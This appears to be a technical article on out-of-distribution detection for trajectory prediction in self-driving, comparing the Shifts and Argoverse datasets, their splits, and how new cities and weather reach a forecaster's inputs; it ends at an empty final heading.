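# Out-of-distribution detection in driving datasets: the Shifts benchmark and Argoverse compared

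## Background: motion forecasting, distribution shift and the two datasets

Motion forecasting, which many papers call trajectory prediction, predicts where vehicles, pedestrians and other road users will be over the next few seconds from their recent movements and a map of the road. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because it cannot change speed instantly, so its planning software must leave room for where other cars may be in three or five seconds. Companies tend to collect their training data in the few cities where they run a test fleet, but want to drive elsewhere too. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to detect, while the car is driving, that a traffic scene differs from the recordings its forecasting model was trained on.

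Most earlier work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for self-driving cars dealt with perception, the software that recognises objects in sensor data. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a planner acts on predicted futures, so a check that only inspects sensor frames can miss a wrong forecast. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes OOD detection for forecasting as recent and relatively underexplored. Two of the datasets researchers use for it are Shifts, from the Russian technology company Yandex, and Argoverse, from the American self-driving company Argo AI.

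### What a forecasting model takes in and gives out

In both datasets, the forecasting model works from tracks and an HD map, not camera images. Perception software produces the tracks from sensor readings, and each track lists a road user's positions at regular intervals. In Shifts, a vehicle's track also includes its velocity, acceleration and orientation, while the first version of Argoverse gives only the centre point of each object, seen from above. The HD map is a detailed map of lanes, their directions and similar features, and the one in Shifts includes speed limits, crossings and the state of the traffic lights. Some models take this data as a bird's-eye image drawn from the tracks and the map. Yandex supplies ready-made images of this kind, 128 by 128 pixels with each pixel covering a square metre.

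When a car approaches a T-junction, a model for Shifts receives the last five seconds of the car's motion, the tracks of nearby road users, and the lanes. This input doesn't show whether the driver wants to go left or right, so the model returns several possible futures with weights that sum to one, such as 0.6 for a left turn and 0.4 for a right. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example in which a simple baseline program predicted both a right turn and going straight, each at several speeds, for a car pulling away from a stop line.

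Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, write such a forecast as a probability distribution over the future path y of one vehicle, given all the tracks X and the map I:

p(y | X, I) = Σₖ πₖ ∏ₜ N(yₜ; μₖₜ, σ²ₖₜ)

Here k indexes the possible futures (five in the model), πₖ is the weight of future k, and t indexes the time steps. At each step the model predicts a bell curve N centered on position μ, with a spread σ that is larger where the prediction is less certain.

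The usual measure of accuracy is displacement error, the distance in metres between predicted and true positions. Its average over all time steps is the average displacement error (ADE), and its value at the last step is the final displacement error (FDE). When a model predicts several paths, the "min" versions count only the best one, while the "weighted" versions average over all of them using the model's weights. The two datasets define minADE differently. On Argoverse, Chang and colleagues compute it on the path whose endpoint is closest to the truth, whereas Shifts uses the path with the lowest average error. Argoverse results also allow one, three, six or nine paths, while Shifts allows up to five. These differences alone make error figures from the two datasets incomparable, and the datasets also require forecasts over different time horizons.

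Under the weighted errors, a path that no driver would take can also score as well as a sensible prediction. Suppose the two possible endpoints at the T-junction, left and right, are 20 metres apart. A model that puts half its weight on each has a weighted FDE of 10 metres whichever way the car turns. A model that predicts a single path straight ahead, ending midway between the two, also scores 10 metres. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) show in *Shifts* that, in ambiguous situations, a model that always outputs one central path has the lowest expected weighted ADE. They therefore added a measure based on negative log-likelihood (NLL), a loss that is high when the model gave low probability to what happened. This measure does penalise the path between the two roads.

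### Distribution shift and the OOD score

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later applied to. Many forecasting models are built on the assumption that no shift occurs. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that this assumption rarely holds in practice. Test data from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and other test data are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

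Whoever divides up the data decides what counts as "differently". Shifts is divided by city and precipitation, so a car reversing down a dry Moscow street is ID even though it looks odd, while ordinary driving along an empty straight road in Ann Arbor is OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, keep anomaly detection separate from OOD detection because a strange input may come from a sparse region of the training distribution.

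Li and colleagues study image classifiers, where researchers distinguish two kinds of shift. Covariate shift changes how the input looks, but the correct label is still one the model can give, as when cartoons replace photographs. Semantic shift introduces a class the model has no label for, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Forecasting has no list of classes, so the distinction applies only loosely. A model trained in Moscow can still output the correct path for a car in Tel Aviv, so a change of city is closer to covariate shift. Expectations formed on image benchmarks, where the OOD pictures often show new classes, may therefore not hold for forecasting.

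An OOD detector gives each input an OOD score, which should be higher the less the input resembles the training data. An engineer picks a threshold and treats every input that scores above it as OOD. The detector has to compute the score from the observed tracks and the map alone, because the future motion that would reveal a bad forecast has not happened yet. Its designers also normally have no OOD examples to train it on.

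### Accuracy under shift, detecting shift, and estimating error

A model is robust if it stays accurate in a new city, even without an OOD detector. Robustness is measured by comparing displacement error on ID and OOD data, but a smaller increase in error does not always mean a better model. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) tested models on scenes altered by removing many irrelevant road users. Final displacement error rose by 12% for a naive model, which saw neither the map nor other road users, and by 21% for Wayformer, a much stronger model. Yet on the altered scenes the naive model was still off by 12.8 metres, compared with 2.9 for Wayformer. Navarro and colleagues explain that a weak predictor may degrade little because its predictions were already poor.

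Shift detection aims to identify inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, so a detector could be right to flag a scene in Tel Aviv even if the forecast for that scene is perfect.

Estimating the error of a single forecast is another separate problem, because large errors also occur on inputs similar to the training data. The standard example is a T-junction, where the model may have seen thousands of similar scenes and still cannot predict which way a particular driver will turn. Researchers call this data, or aleatoric, uncertainty, to distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Li and colleagues argue that scores based on a classifier's uncertainty measure doubt about the label, not doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

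Wiederer and colleagues compared several scores on one forecasting model using Shifts, and found that the best score for OOD detection was poor at estimating forecast error. That score came from a statistical model of the latent features, which are the numbers that the first part of a forecasting network (the encoder) produces from a scene. It reached an AUROC of 56.8%, where AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input and 50% is guessing. A small network trained to predict the forecast's error reached 52.3%. To test error estimation, they discarded the forecasts with the most suspicious scores first and tracked the average error of the rest, so lower is better. The error network scored 0.232, close to the 0.190 of a perfect ordering, while the feature-based detector scored 0.440, not far from the 0.536 of a random one. The gap in error estimation is large,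 but both methods are close to guessing at detection, so their ranking there is weak evidence that one is the better detector.

Malinin and colleagues instead call robustness and uncertainty "two halves of a common whole". They want a single uncertainty estimate that rises with the likely error, whether or not a shift caused the error. This is a sensible goal for a planner that has to decide when to slow down, but the same estimate won't necessarily distinguish scenes in Moscow from scenes in Tel Aviv. Their own baseline models, which used uncertainty as the OOD score, reached AUROCs between 50.9% and 52.8% on the final test data. Malinin and colleagues suggest that high data uncertainty in all the scenes may be the cause.

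### Size, timing and purpose of the datasets

*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes the second version of Argoverse as a harder successor, made because results on the first had begun to level off.

| | Shifts | Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of paper | 2021 | 2019 | 2023 |
| Scenes | 600,000 | 324,557 | 250,000 |
| Scene length | 10 s | 5 s | 11 s |
| Observed, then predicted | 5 s, then 5 s | 2 s, then 3 s | 5 s, then 6 s |
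| Positions per second | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Locations | Moscow, Skolkovo, Innopolis, Ann Arbor, Modiin, Tel Aviv | Pittsburgh, Miami | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. |
| Official OOD split | Yes | No | No |

A scene is one short recording with all its tracked road users and the map. The datasets differ in how many forecasts each scene requires. In Argoverse 1, the model predicts the future of a single "focal" vehicle. Argoverse 2 also has one focal road user, which may be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and others nearby are marked for models that forecast several at once. A Shifts scene usually has many prediction requests, which are vehicles whose future the model has to predict. The official Shifts training set has 388,406 scenes and about 5.6 million usable requests, or between 14 and 15 per scene. A count of "samples" in Shifts can therefore mean scenes or requests.

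For OOD detection, the most important difference between the datasets is their purpose. Yandex built Shifts to test how models behave under distribution shift. Its official split uses dry scenes from Moscow for training and reserves scenes from other cities, some with rain or snow, for the OOD tests. Every scene has tags for location, season, time of day and precipitation. Malinin and colleagues intend these tags for analysis, not for building models.

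Argo AI built Argoverse to rank forecasting models by accuracy on a public leaderboard. Chang and colleagues divided each of Argoverse 1's two cities into separate areas for training, validation and testing, so models are tested on new streets in familiar cities. Wilson and colleagues split Argoverse 2 at random. Neither version labels any scene as OOD, so anyone testing a detector on them must first define OOD. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) evaluates one method on both Shifts and Argoverse 1. It uses the official split by city and weather for Shifts, but removes particular manoeuvres from the training data for Argoverse 1.

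The purpose also shaped the choice of scenes. Wilson and colleagues write that "much of driving is boring", and both versions of Argoverse favour more interesting scenes. For the first version, Chang and colleagues searched 1,006 hours of driving for vehicles at intersections, turning, changing lanes or in dense traffic, and found them in 320 of those hours. Malinin and colleagues report that their sampling for Shifts favoured scenes on which Yandex's own forecasting system made mistakes, so Wilson and colleagues are only partly right to list Shifts as a dataset without such a search. The ID scenes in Shifts are therefore probably harder than everyday Moscow traffic, and a detector that reacts to difficulty will react to many of them.

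### Similar names

"Shifts" is also the name of the whole collection that Malinin and colleagues released, which covers three tasks: driving, predicting temperature or precipitation from a table of weather measurements, and translating English into Russian. The weather task is unrelated to the rain and snow in the driving scenes. Confusing the tasks would mislead anyone reading off a score, because the same 2021 paper reports AUROCs of about 80% or more for weather and translation but no more than 52.8% for driving.

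SHIFT, written in capitals without a final s, is a synthetic dataset unrelated to Shifts. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) generated it in the driving simulator CARLA, with camera images, laser scans and gradual changes in rain, fog and daylight. It is mainly for perception, although trajectory forecasting is listed as a supported task. ControlledShifts re-divides the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which is separate from both Shifts and Argoverse. SafeShift is a method for splitting driving data by how risky the scenes are. De Vita and colleagues in places cite the SafeShift paper where they mean the Yandex dataset.

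The name "Argoverse" is also ambiguous. Argoverse 1 and Argoverse 2 each include raw sensor recordings for perception research and a motion forecasting dataset, which is a separate download with its own scenes.

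## What a new city or bad weather changes in driving data

A forecasting model receives tracks and a map, so a new city or snowfall can only affect an OOD detector by changing those inputs. Driving on the left changes them a great deal, while a local habit of cutting in at junctions may hardly change them and still change the movements the model has to predict.

Ullrich, McMaster and Graichen (2024), in *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions*, separate these two cases formally. They describe a domain by its possible inputs and their distribution P(X), and a task by its possible outcomes and the function that leads from inputs to outcomes. One traffic scene can have several futures, so for forecasting a conditional distribution P(Y | X) fits better than a function:

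P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

X stands for the observed tracks and the map, and Y for the future motion. An input change alters P(X), for example when cars drive faster or there are many scooters on the road. A behaviour change alters P(Y | X), so drivers act differently even when the nearby road users, speeds and lanes are the same.

### Roads, road users and speeds

Street layouts vary even within one country. Wilson and colleagues point out that most roads in Miami run north-south or east-west, while Pittsburgh's generally don't follow such a grid. Many forecasting models never receive the compass direction, because each scene is rotated to match the target vehicle's heading, but they still receive the angles at which streets meet and the curves of the lanes. Grasselli, Porrello and Grazia (2025) note in *CAMNet* that roundabouts are less common in the United States than in European cities,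 so a model trained on Argoverse 2 has probably learned little about them.

The mix of road users varies widely between cities. Motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit, according to Wilson and colleagues. In *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) filmed six sites in Taiwan by drone, where pedestrians, cyclists and riders of scooters and motorcycles made up 69.9% of road users. They report a share of 10.0% for Argoverse 2 and 46.3% for nuPlan, a dataset for planning software that, like Argoverse 2, includes Pittsburgh and comes mostly from American cities. The gap between these two datasets is probably due partly to how each company detected, labelled and selected its road users.

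Individual streets differ a lot even when they are all recorded the same way. *DeepUrban* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026) reports a share of 97.4% at a Munich junction beside a pedestrian area, about 66% at two other German sites, and 32.6% at a junction in San Francisco. It also gives road densities of 36 km per 100 square kilometres for America, 68 for Asia and 181 for Germany. Those averages include a lot of empty land, so they are a poor guide to city centres.

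Traffic density is hard to compare across datasets. Wilson and colleagues count an average of 73 tracks per scene in Argoverse 2, 50 in Argoverse 1 and 29 in Shifts. Busier streets would raise this number, but so would longer scenes, sensors with a longer range, or a tracker that often loses a car and starts a new track for it. The dataset Grasselli and colleagues built in Modena, Italy, is an extreme case. It uses position messages that cars broadcast to each other, and about 98% of its scenes contain a single vehicle because few cars have the equipment to transmit. A detector could distinguish this dataset from Argoverse 2 by counting vehicles, without measuring anything about Italian traffic.

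A different speed limit changes the forecaster's input by changing how fast cars drive. At 50 km/h a car covers 69 metres in five seconds, and at 60 km/h it covers 83. The Shifts map also includes the speed limit, so a detector could react to it even when every car in a scene is stationary. The Argoverse 2 map has no speed limits and, according to Grasselli and colleagues, no traffic lights or road signs. They also found many stationary or very slow vehicles in Argoverse 2, and fewer in Modena.

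Headway, the time between one car and the next passing the same point, also varies between datasets. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) compared headways in five driving datasets and found that the distributions differed between all five, even between two sets of German motorway recordings. With many observations, a statistical test can detect very small differences, so these differences may not affect a forecasting model.

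### When the same scene leads to a different outcome

Local traffic rules can change what a car is likely to do next, even when the tracks, the lanes and the traffic light are identical. In most of the United States, a driver stopped at a red light in the right-hand lane may turn right once the way is clear, while in most of Europe the driver has to wait for green.

If P(X) is the same in two cities, a detector that uses only the inputs cannot distinguish them. Its OOD score is a function s(x) of the input, so the scores have the same distribution in both cities and the AUROC is 50%, regardless of the encoder or the amount of training data.

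*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reports a possible real case from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Drivers who cut in ahead of a self-driving car accepted a median gap of 7.58 metres, 1.99 metres less than ahead of a human driver. If the data don't mark which cars are self-driving, two scenes could have the same inputs but different odds of a cut-in. However, the evidence is observational, and the self-driving car keeps a larger distance to the car in front, which leaves more room to cut in. The tracks record that distance, so part of the effect may come from a change in the inputs.

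Most changes in driving behaviour probably leave some trace in the inputs, because the inputs include the seconds of driving observed before the forecast begins. In a city where drivers often cut in at short distances, some nearby cars will have done so during those seconds. The trace will be faint if the habit only appears in rare situations, such as a right turn on red.

### Training in one city and testing in another

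The cleanest experiments keep the sensors and file format fixed and change only the place. nuPlan comes close, with recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, although the models tested are planners, which choose a path for the self-driving car itself. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a planner trained only in Las Vegas lost 53.8% of its open-loop score, which compares its plans with what the recorded driver did. It did worst in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

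*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) reports a milder result on the same four cities. The benefit of fine-tuning on three of them for 500 extra steps carried over almost fully between the American cities, but only partially to Singapore. This doesn't contradict the large drop for a planner trained only in Las Vegas, because it measures only the benefit of the extra training. Boston and Singapore differ in road geometry and traffic rules as well as driving side, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) points out. Driving side isn't a factor in Shifts or Argoverse, since traffic drives on the right in all their cities.

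Chen and colleagues used their Taiwanese recordings to compare a change of place with a change of time. They tested two forecasting models, MTR and Wayformer, and measured Brier-FDE, which is the endpoint error plus a penalty for giving the best path a low probability.

| Test data | MTR | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random division, same sites | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| New sites | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| Late morning, after training on rush hour | 0.42 | 0.76 |

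New sites more than doubled the error, while a quieter time of day hardly affected it, though there were only six sites. When scenes are split at random, training and test scenes come from the same junctions, so a model can memorise the usual paths there. Part of the increase in error at new sites comes from losing that advantage. MTR is especially vulnerable to this loss because it starts from a list of typical endpoints computed from the training data.

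Prediction error doesn't always grow with distance from the training site. Selzer and Flohr trained a model only on data from the Munich junction and measured its final displacement error (FDE) for vehicles after four seconds. The error was 0.68 metres in Munich and 0.80 in San Francisco, but 1.14 on the three German sites together, which include a car park with irregular driving. Adding the other German sites to the training data raised the San Francisco error to 0.98 metres, while adding San Francisco scenes lowered it to 0.60. These results suggest that the type of site can matter more than the country, but the San Francisco test set has only about 21 scenes, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

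### Transfer between whole datasets

When the test data come from another company, the sensors, tracker, map format and choice of scenes change along with the streets. These differences make comparisons across datasets largely infeasible, according to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, though recent work on common formats has helped.

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, removed as many of these differences between Argoverse 2 and Waymo as they could. They used five seconds of history and a 4.1-second forecast for both, and kept only the map elements common to both. QCNet, a large forecasting model, had a minFDE of 0.70 metres when trained and tested on Waymo. When tested on Argoverse 2, its error was 0.52 metres (74%) higher.

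A smaller model that describes paths as polynomials had a 78% higher single-path ADE on Argoverse 2 after training on Waymo. When Yao and colleagues trained it on Argoverse 2 instead, its error was about 2% lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. OOD data can therefore be easier than ID data. Yao and colleagues suggest that the longer history may have moved Waymo's difficult manoeuvres into the observed part of the scene, which makes the forecast easier, and that Argoverse 2's noisier tracks may also contribute. Neither explanation involves geography, and they leave the question open.

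The two versions of Argoverse pose a similar problem. Wilson and colleagues trained a model on three-second forecasts from Argoverse 1. Its minFDE was 1.14 metres on that dataset and 1.88 metres on Argoverse 2 over the same horizon. For six-second forecasts on Argoverse 2, its minFDE was 6.82 metres, compared with 2.91 for a model trained on Argoverse 2, but this gap reflects the longer horizon as well as the change of dataset. Argoverse 2 also includes both cities from Argoverse 1, so new streets can explain only part of the increase in error.

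*COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took a QCNet trained on Argoverse 2 and tested it on recordings from Daejeon and Sejong in South Korea. It then compared three ways of using Korean training data.

| Training | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 only | 0.767 | 1.460 |
| Korean data only | 0.540 | 2.720 |
| Argoverse 2, then all parts fine-tuned | 0.205 | 0.721 |
| Argoverse 2, then only the decoder fine-tuned | 0.182 | 0.444 |

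For a rough comparison, the QCNet that Yao and colleagues trained on Argoverse 2 had a minADE of 0.40 metres and a minFDE of 0.70 metres on that dataset, over nearly the same prediction horizon. The transferred model's errors on the Korean data are about twice as large. Differences in Korean driving may be one cause, but the shorter history may be another, since the Korean scenes have two seconds of it and the model was trained with five. Park and colleagues mention aggressive lane changes and frequent cut-ins, but don't measure them.

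The best result, in the last row, came from keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the decoder, which turns features into paths. So the American encoder still produced useful features for Korean roads. This matters for detectors that use latent features, because a scene can be new to the decoder while its features look fairly ordinary, although the experiment did not test whether Korean and American features can be told apart.

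When Ullrich and colleagues moved MTR from Waymo to simulated German roads, its minFDE rose from 1.63 to 3.48 metres. A model trained only on the simulated roads did even worse there, at 5.27 metres, but fine-tuning the Waymo model brought its error down to 1.22 metres. Similarly, *STEP* (2025) found that models trained on Argoverse 2 did substantially worse on rounD, a set of German roundabout recordings, and that fine-tuning on a small part of rounD made up most of the difference.

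Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tried to predict such losses from the inputs. They trained one encoder on 24 datasets, including both versions of Argoverse but not Shifts, and summarised the latent features of each dataset as a multivariate bell curve. To compare two datasets they used the KL divergence:

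D(P ‖ Q) = E[log p(x) − log q(x)], with x drawn from P

P is the test dataset and Q the training dataset. The value is large when the test data contain many scenes that would be very unlikely in the training data. Over 552 pairs of datasets, the value had a rank correlation of 0.811 with QCNet's error, where 1 would mean that both gave the same ordering of the pairs. The ratio of mean speeds alone reached 0.624, so a good part of the difference between datasets is how fast things move. Some of the 24 datasets show pedestrians and others motorways, which makes the pairs easier to rank than pairs of similar cities would be.

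The divergence also depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. It was 358 for training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes, a dataset from the United States and Singapore, and 36,602 when the two were swapped. Waymo includes scenes similar to most of those in nuScenes, plus many that are unlike anything in nuScenes. The same could happen with cities. If the streets of a quiet suburb resemble some part of Moscow, a detector trained in Moscow is unlikely to flag them.

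### Rain, snow and the tracks

The transfer experiments above change the place, and none of them isolates the weather. Basic mechanics gives an idea of what to expect. Leaving out the driver's reaction time, a car at speed v needs at least this distance to stop:

d = v² / (2μg)

g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the grip between tyre and road. With round values for μ of 0.7 on dry asphalt, 0.5 on wet asphalt and 0.2 on packed snow, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 14, 20 and 49 metres to stop. The hardest possible braking is about 7, 5 and 2 m/s². Everyday braking is around 2 or 3 m/s², so drivers can approach a junction much as usual on a wet road, but on packed snow their normal braking may exceed the available grip. They have to brake earlier, drive more slowly or leave a longer gap, and these changes appear in the tracks. Real drivers may adapt more or less than the formula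 suggests.

Bad weather also affects the sensors. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and snowflakes or spray reflect some of the pulses before they reach another car. Drops on the lens and low contrast degrade camera images. Rain and snow affect radar less because of its longer wavelength, but radar gives a coarser outline of each object. Perception software that combines these readings may detect a distant car later, briefly lose track of it or place it slightly to one side.

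Small position errors can become large speed errors. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, a speed computed from two successive positions has an error with standard deviation √2·σ/Δt, where Δt is the time between them. If σ is 10 centimetres, the speed error is 1.4 m/s at Argoverse's ten positions per second and 0.7 m/s at the five per second in Shifts. Trackers smooth their output, so the real errors should be smaller, but the same snowfall could still distort speeds more in one dataset than in the other.

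Suppose a car approaches a T-junction in heavy snow. The driver arrives at 30 km/h instead of 50, stays well behind the next car and follows the ruts in the snow, half a metre from the middle of the lane. The lidar loses the car for two time steps, and the car's measured position jitters. The HD map still shows the lanes where they were in summer. A photograph would show the snow, but the forecaster's input shows a slow, slightly off-centre car with a long gap ahead and a jittery track. Each of these features also occurs in dry weather, for example when a driver is looking for a parking space or a lorry blocks the sensor's view. A detector can only recognise the scene as unusual if the combination is rare in the training data.

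For Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues deliberately included recordings made in rain and snow, but the forecasting scenes don't show the snow. The bird's-eye images that come with Shifts don't show snow either.

Snow also changes how a car behaves given the same inputs. A car travelling at 30 km/h ten metres before the stop line needs 5 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 18 on packed snow. Its track up to that moment can be identical in both cases, but it can stop at the line on asphalt and will slide over it on snow.

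Slower traffic can also mislead a tester by reducing displacement error. A forecast that is 10% off in distance travelled misses by 6.9 metres after five seconds at 50 km/h, but by only 4.2 metres at 30 km/h. Displacement error could therefore fall in snow even if the model handles snow no better than dry roads.

### Which shifts reach the forecaster

The strengths in this table are judgements from the evidence above, not measured distances.

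| Shift | What reaches the forecaster | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Driving side | Lane directions, position of oncoming cars | Strong, but absent from Shifts and Argoverse |
| Road layout and junction type | Map, shape of the tracks | Strong |
| Mix of road users | Number, type and speed of tracks | Strong where scooters or pedestrians dominate |
| Speed limit | Speeds, and in Shifts also the map | Moderate |
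| Traffic density | Number of tracks, gaps | Moderate, with little effect on accuracy in Taiwan |
| Different sensors or tracker | Noise, length and number of tracks | Can be strong without any change in traffic |
| Rain | Slightly different speeds and gaps, some noise | Weak |
| Heavy snow | Slower cars, longer gaps, more noise | Moderate, but similar to slow traffic on dry roads |
| Appearance of rain or snow | Nothing | None |
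| Local rules and customs | Only what road users have already done | Weak or none |

Unfamiliar junction types are a sensible first test because they change both the map and the tracks. For snow, a useful check before running any detector is to compare speeds, gaps and jitter in snowy and dry scenes from the same city. If the distributions of these features barely differ, both individually and jointly, an AUROC near 50% may be the best a detector can achieve with these inputs.

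## The Shifts split: dry Moscow against other cities

The official split of Shifts, which Malinin and colleagues call the canonical partition, uses only two of the scene tags, city and precipitation. A scene counts as dry if no rain, sleet or snow was falling. All ID scenes are dry, while the OOD scenes can be dry or wet.

### The canonical partition

Shifts divides its 600,000 scenes into three portions: 500,000 for training, 50,000 for development and 50,000 for evaluation. Each portion includes scenes from all six cities and all kinds of weather. The canonical partition uses only some of the scenes in each portion.

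| Part | ID scenes (dry Moscow) | OOD scenes | Cities in the OOD scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 388,406 | None | None |
| Development | 27,036 | 9,569 | Skolkovo, Modiin, Innopolis |
| Evaluation | 26,865 | 9,939 | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor |

Researchers use the development scenes while they build a model, for example to choose its settings, and the evaluation scenes to measure the final result. The two sets contain different OOD cities, so a detector that has only learned to recognise Innopolis has no advantage in the final test. The separation is weaker for Israel, because Modiin is only about 30 km from Tel Aviv. American roads appear only in the evaluation scenes.

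The OOD scenes are also unevenly divided among the cities. Ann Arbor accounts for 6,617 of the 9,939 OOD evaluation scenes, so an overall score mostly reflects the shift from Moscow to one university town in Michigan. In the development set, more than half of the OOD scenes come from Innopolis, a small technology town near Kazan. Another 2,218 come from Skolkovo, a technology district on the western edge of Moscow, where drivers and traffic rules are presumably much the same as in the training data.

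The partition leaves out 138,185 scenes, or 23% of the dataset. Half of these are wet Moscow scenes. Another 49,496 come from the other five cities but belong to the training portion, where the partition allows only Moscow. Most of the rest come from a development city but belong to the evaluation portion, or come from an evaluation city but belong to the development portion. The partition also drops sleet from the development set, which removes 75 scenes.

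### Season and time of day

Descriptions of Shifts often mention more shifts than the split contains. *Shifts Challenge*, Yandex Research's page for the competition built around the dataset, lists location, season, time of day and precipitation as changes to which models should be robust. De Vita and colleagues also include time of day when they summarise the shifts in their Shifts experiment, but mention only new cities and precipitation when they describe the split itself.

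At least 23% of the scenes in the canonical Moscow training set are from night or twilight, although Yandex Research's competition announcement, *Shifts Challenge at NeurIPS 2021*, describes them as daytime recordings. The set has 388,406 scenes, but the whole training portion has only 299,065 daylight scenes across all six cities, so at least 89,341 of the Moscow scenes must have been recorded in darkness or twilight. A detector that treats darkness as new would be wrong about a large part of its training data.

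The training portion has 212,543 summer and autumn scenes and none from spring, so at least 45% of the canonical training set comes from winter. The precipitation tag records whether snow is falling, not whether it is lying on the road. A clear day after a snowfall presumably counts as dry, and Moscow has many such days. The training set therefore probably includes a lot of driving on snowy streets, where braking distances are longer. For snow, the official split separates scenes by whether it is falling, which is a weaker contrast than snowy roads against bare ones.

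Season and time of day may still differ by accident between the ID and OOD scenes. Moscow provides 90% of the training portion but only 61% of the evaluation portion, and the share of night scenes falls from 34% to 26%. If each place has the same share of night scenes in both portions, then about 37% of Moscow scenes are at night, compared with 9% elsewhere. The same calculation for winter gives 61% in Moscow and 26% elsewhere.

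These are rough estimates. For precipitation, where the published counts give the true shares, the method overstates the gap between Moscow and the other cities by four to six percentage points. The gaps for night and winter are much larger than this error, so they are probably real. They describe all five other cities together, however, and Ann Arbor or Tel Aviv could differ. Traffic is usually lighter at night, so a detector that responds to traffic density could react to a difference in recording hours and appear to have detected a new city.

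### How much of the OOD set is weather

Wiederer and colleagues describe the OOD scenes as recorded in adverse weather, like rain or snow, and in cities like Ann Arbor or Tel Aviv. A reader could easily conclude that bad weather makes up about half of the test. The published counts put a much lower limit on it:

1. The evaluation portion has 1,751 scenes with rain, 990 with sleet and 2,985 with snow, or 5,726 wet scenes in all.
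2. Moscow has 30,534 scenes in this portion, and the canonical partition uses the 26,865 dry ones. The other 3,669 are wet.
3. This leaves 5,726 − 3,669 = 2,057 wet scenes for the other five cities together.
4. Even if all of them came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, they would be 2,057 of 9,939 OOD scenes, or 21%.

The true share is probably lower, because the evaluation portion also includes 9,527 scenes from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, and some of the 2,057 wet scenes must come from those cities. If precipitation were equally common in all five cities, about 1,050 of the OOD scenes would be wet, or 11%. Finding the exact number would require counting the tags in the data. For the development set, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1,657 wet scenes out of 9,569, or 17%.

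At least 79% of the OOD evaluation scenes are therefore dry, and every wet scene also comes from an unfamiliar city. The official test has no scene in which only the weather is new, so its overall score can't show whether a method can detect rain or snow.

Comparing wet and dry scenes within the OOD set doesn't separate the effect of weather from that of city. Tel Aviv hardly ever has snow, so nearly all the snowy OOD scenes must come from Ann Arbor. If snowy scenes get higher OOD scores than the rest, the cause could be a difference between the two cities. A comparison within Ann Arbor avoids that problem, but it doesn't measure the effect of snow on streets in Moscow, the training city.

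### Separate tests for weather and city

The partition leaves out the wet Moscow scenes, which provide the missing comparison. Together with the canonical evaluation set, these scenes fill a two-by-two table. All counts come from the evaluation portion.

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 26,865 (ID) | 3,669 (unused) |
| Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | At least 7,882 (OOD) | At most 2,057 (OOD) |

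A weather-only test labels the 3,669 wet Moscow scenes as OOD and compares them with the 26,865 dry ones. A city-only test keeps only the dry scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Both tests use the same model and detector, because the canonical training set contains no wet weather or other cities. The only extra work is scoring the additional scenes and selecting scenes by tag.

The weather-only test should treat rain and snow separately, since snow is likely to change the tracks more. There are enough scenes for this. The whole dataset has 41,821 snowy scenes, and only 9,093 scenes outside Moscow are wet or snowy, so at least 32,728 snowy scenes come from Moscow. Most of these are in the training portion. The canonical training set excludes them, so the model has not seen them, but they may come from the same drives as scenes it has seen. Starting with the evaluation portion, which has at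 least 928 snowy Moscow scenes, avoids this risk.

The tester should also match the scenes on the other tags. Snow falls mostly in winter, so comparing snowy scenes with dry scenes from all seasons would mix the effects of weather and season. Dry winter scenes are the better reference. A city-only test should compare daylight scenes in Ann Arbor with daylight scenes in Moscow, because night scenes outside Moscow appear to be scarce. Matching reduces the number of usable scenes, but with 26,865 ID scenes, the tester can discard many. Reporting Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv separately also helps, since an average over both could hide the fact that a detector works in only one city.

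Testing a shift in time of day or season takes more work. The canonical training set includes night and winter, so treating either as OOD means removing those scenes and retraining the forecasting model. Shifts also has tags for ten kinds of manoeuvre, including left and right turns, so a tester could hold out a manoeuvre, as De Vita and colleagues did on Argoverse 1. The training portion has 254,843 prediction requests tagged as moving left.

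Malinin and colleagues explicitly allow such new splits of the driving data and provide software for making them. Scores on a new split can't be compared with published scores on the canonical split, even for the same detector. A tester should therefore also report the score on the canonical split, and list the tags that define each new test.

### Getting the data

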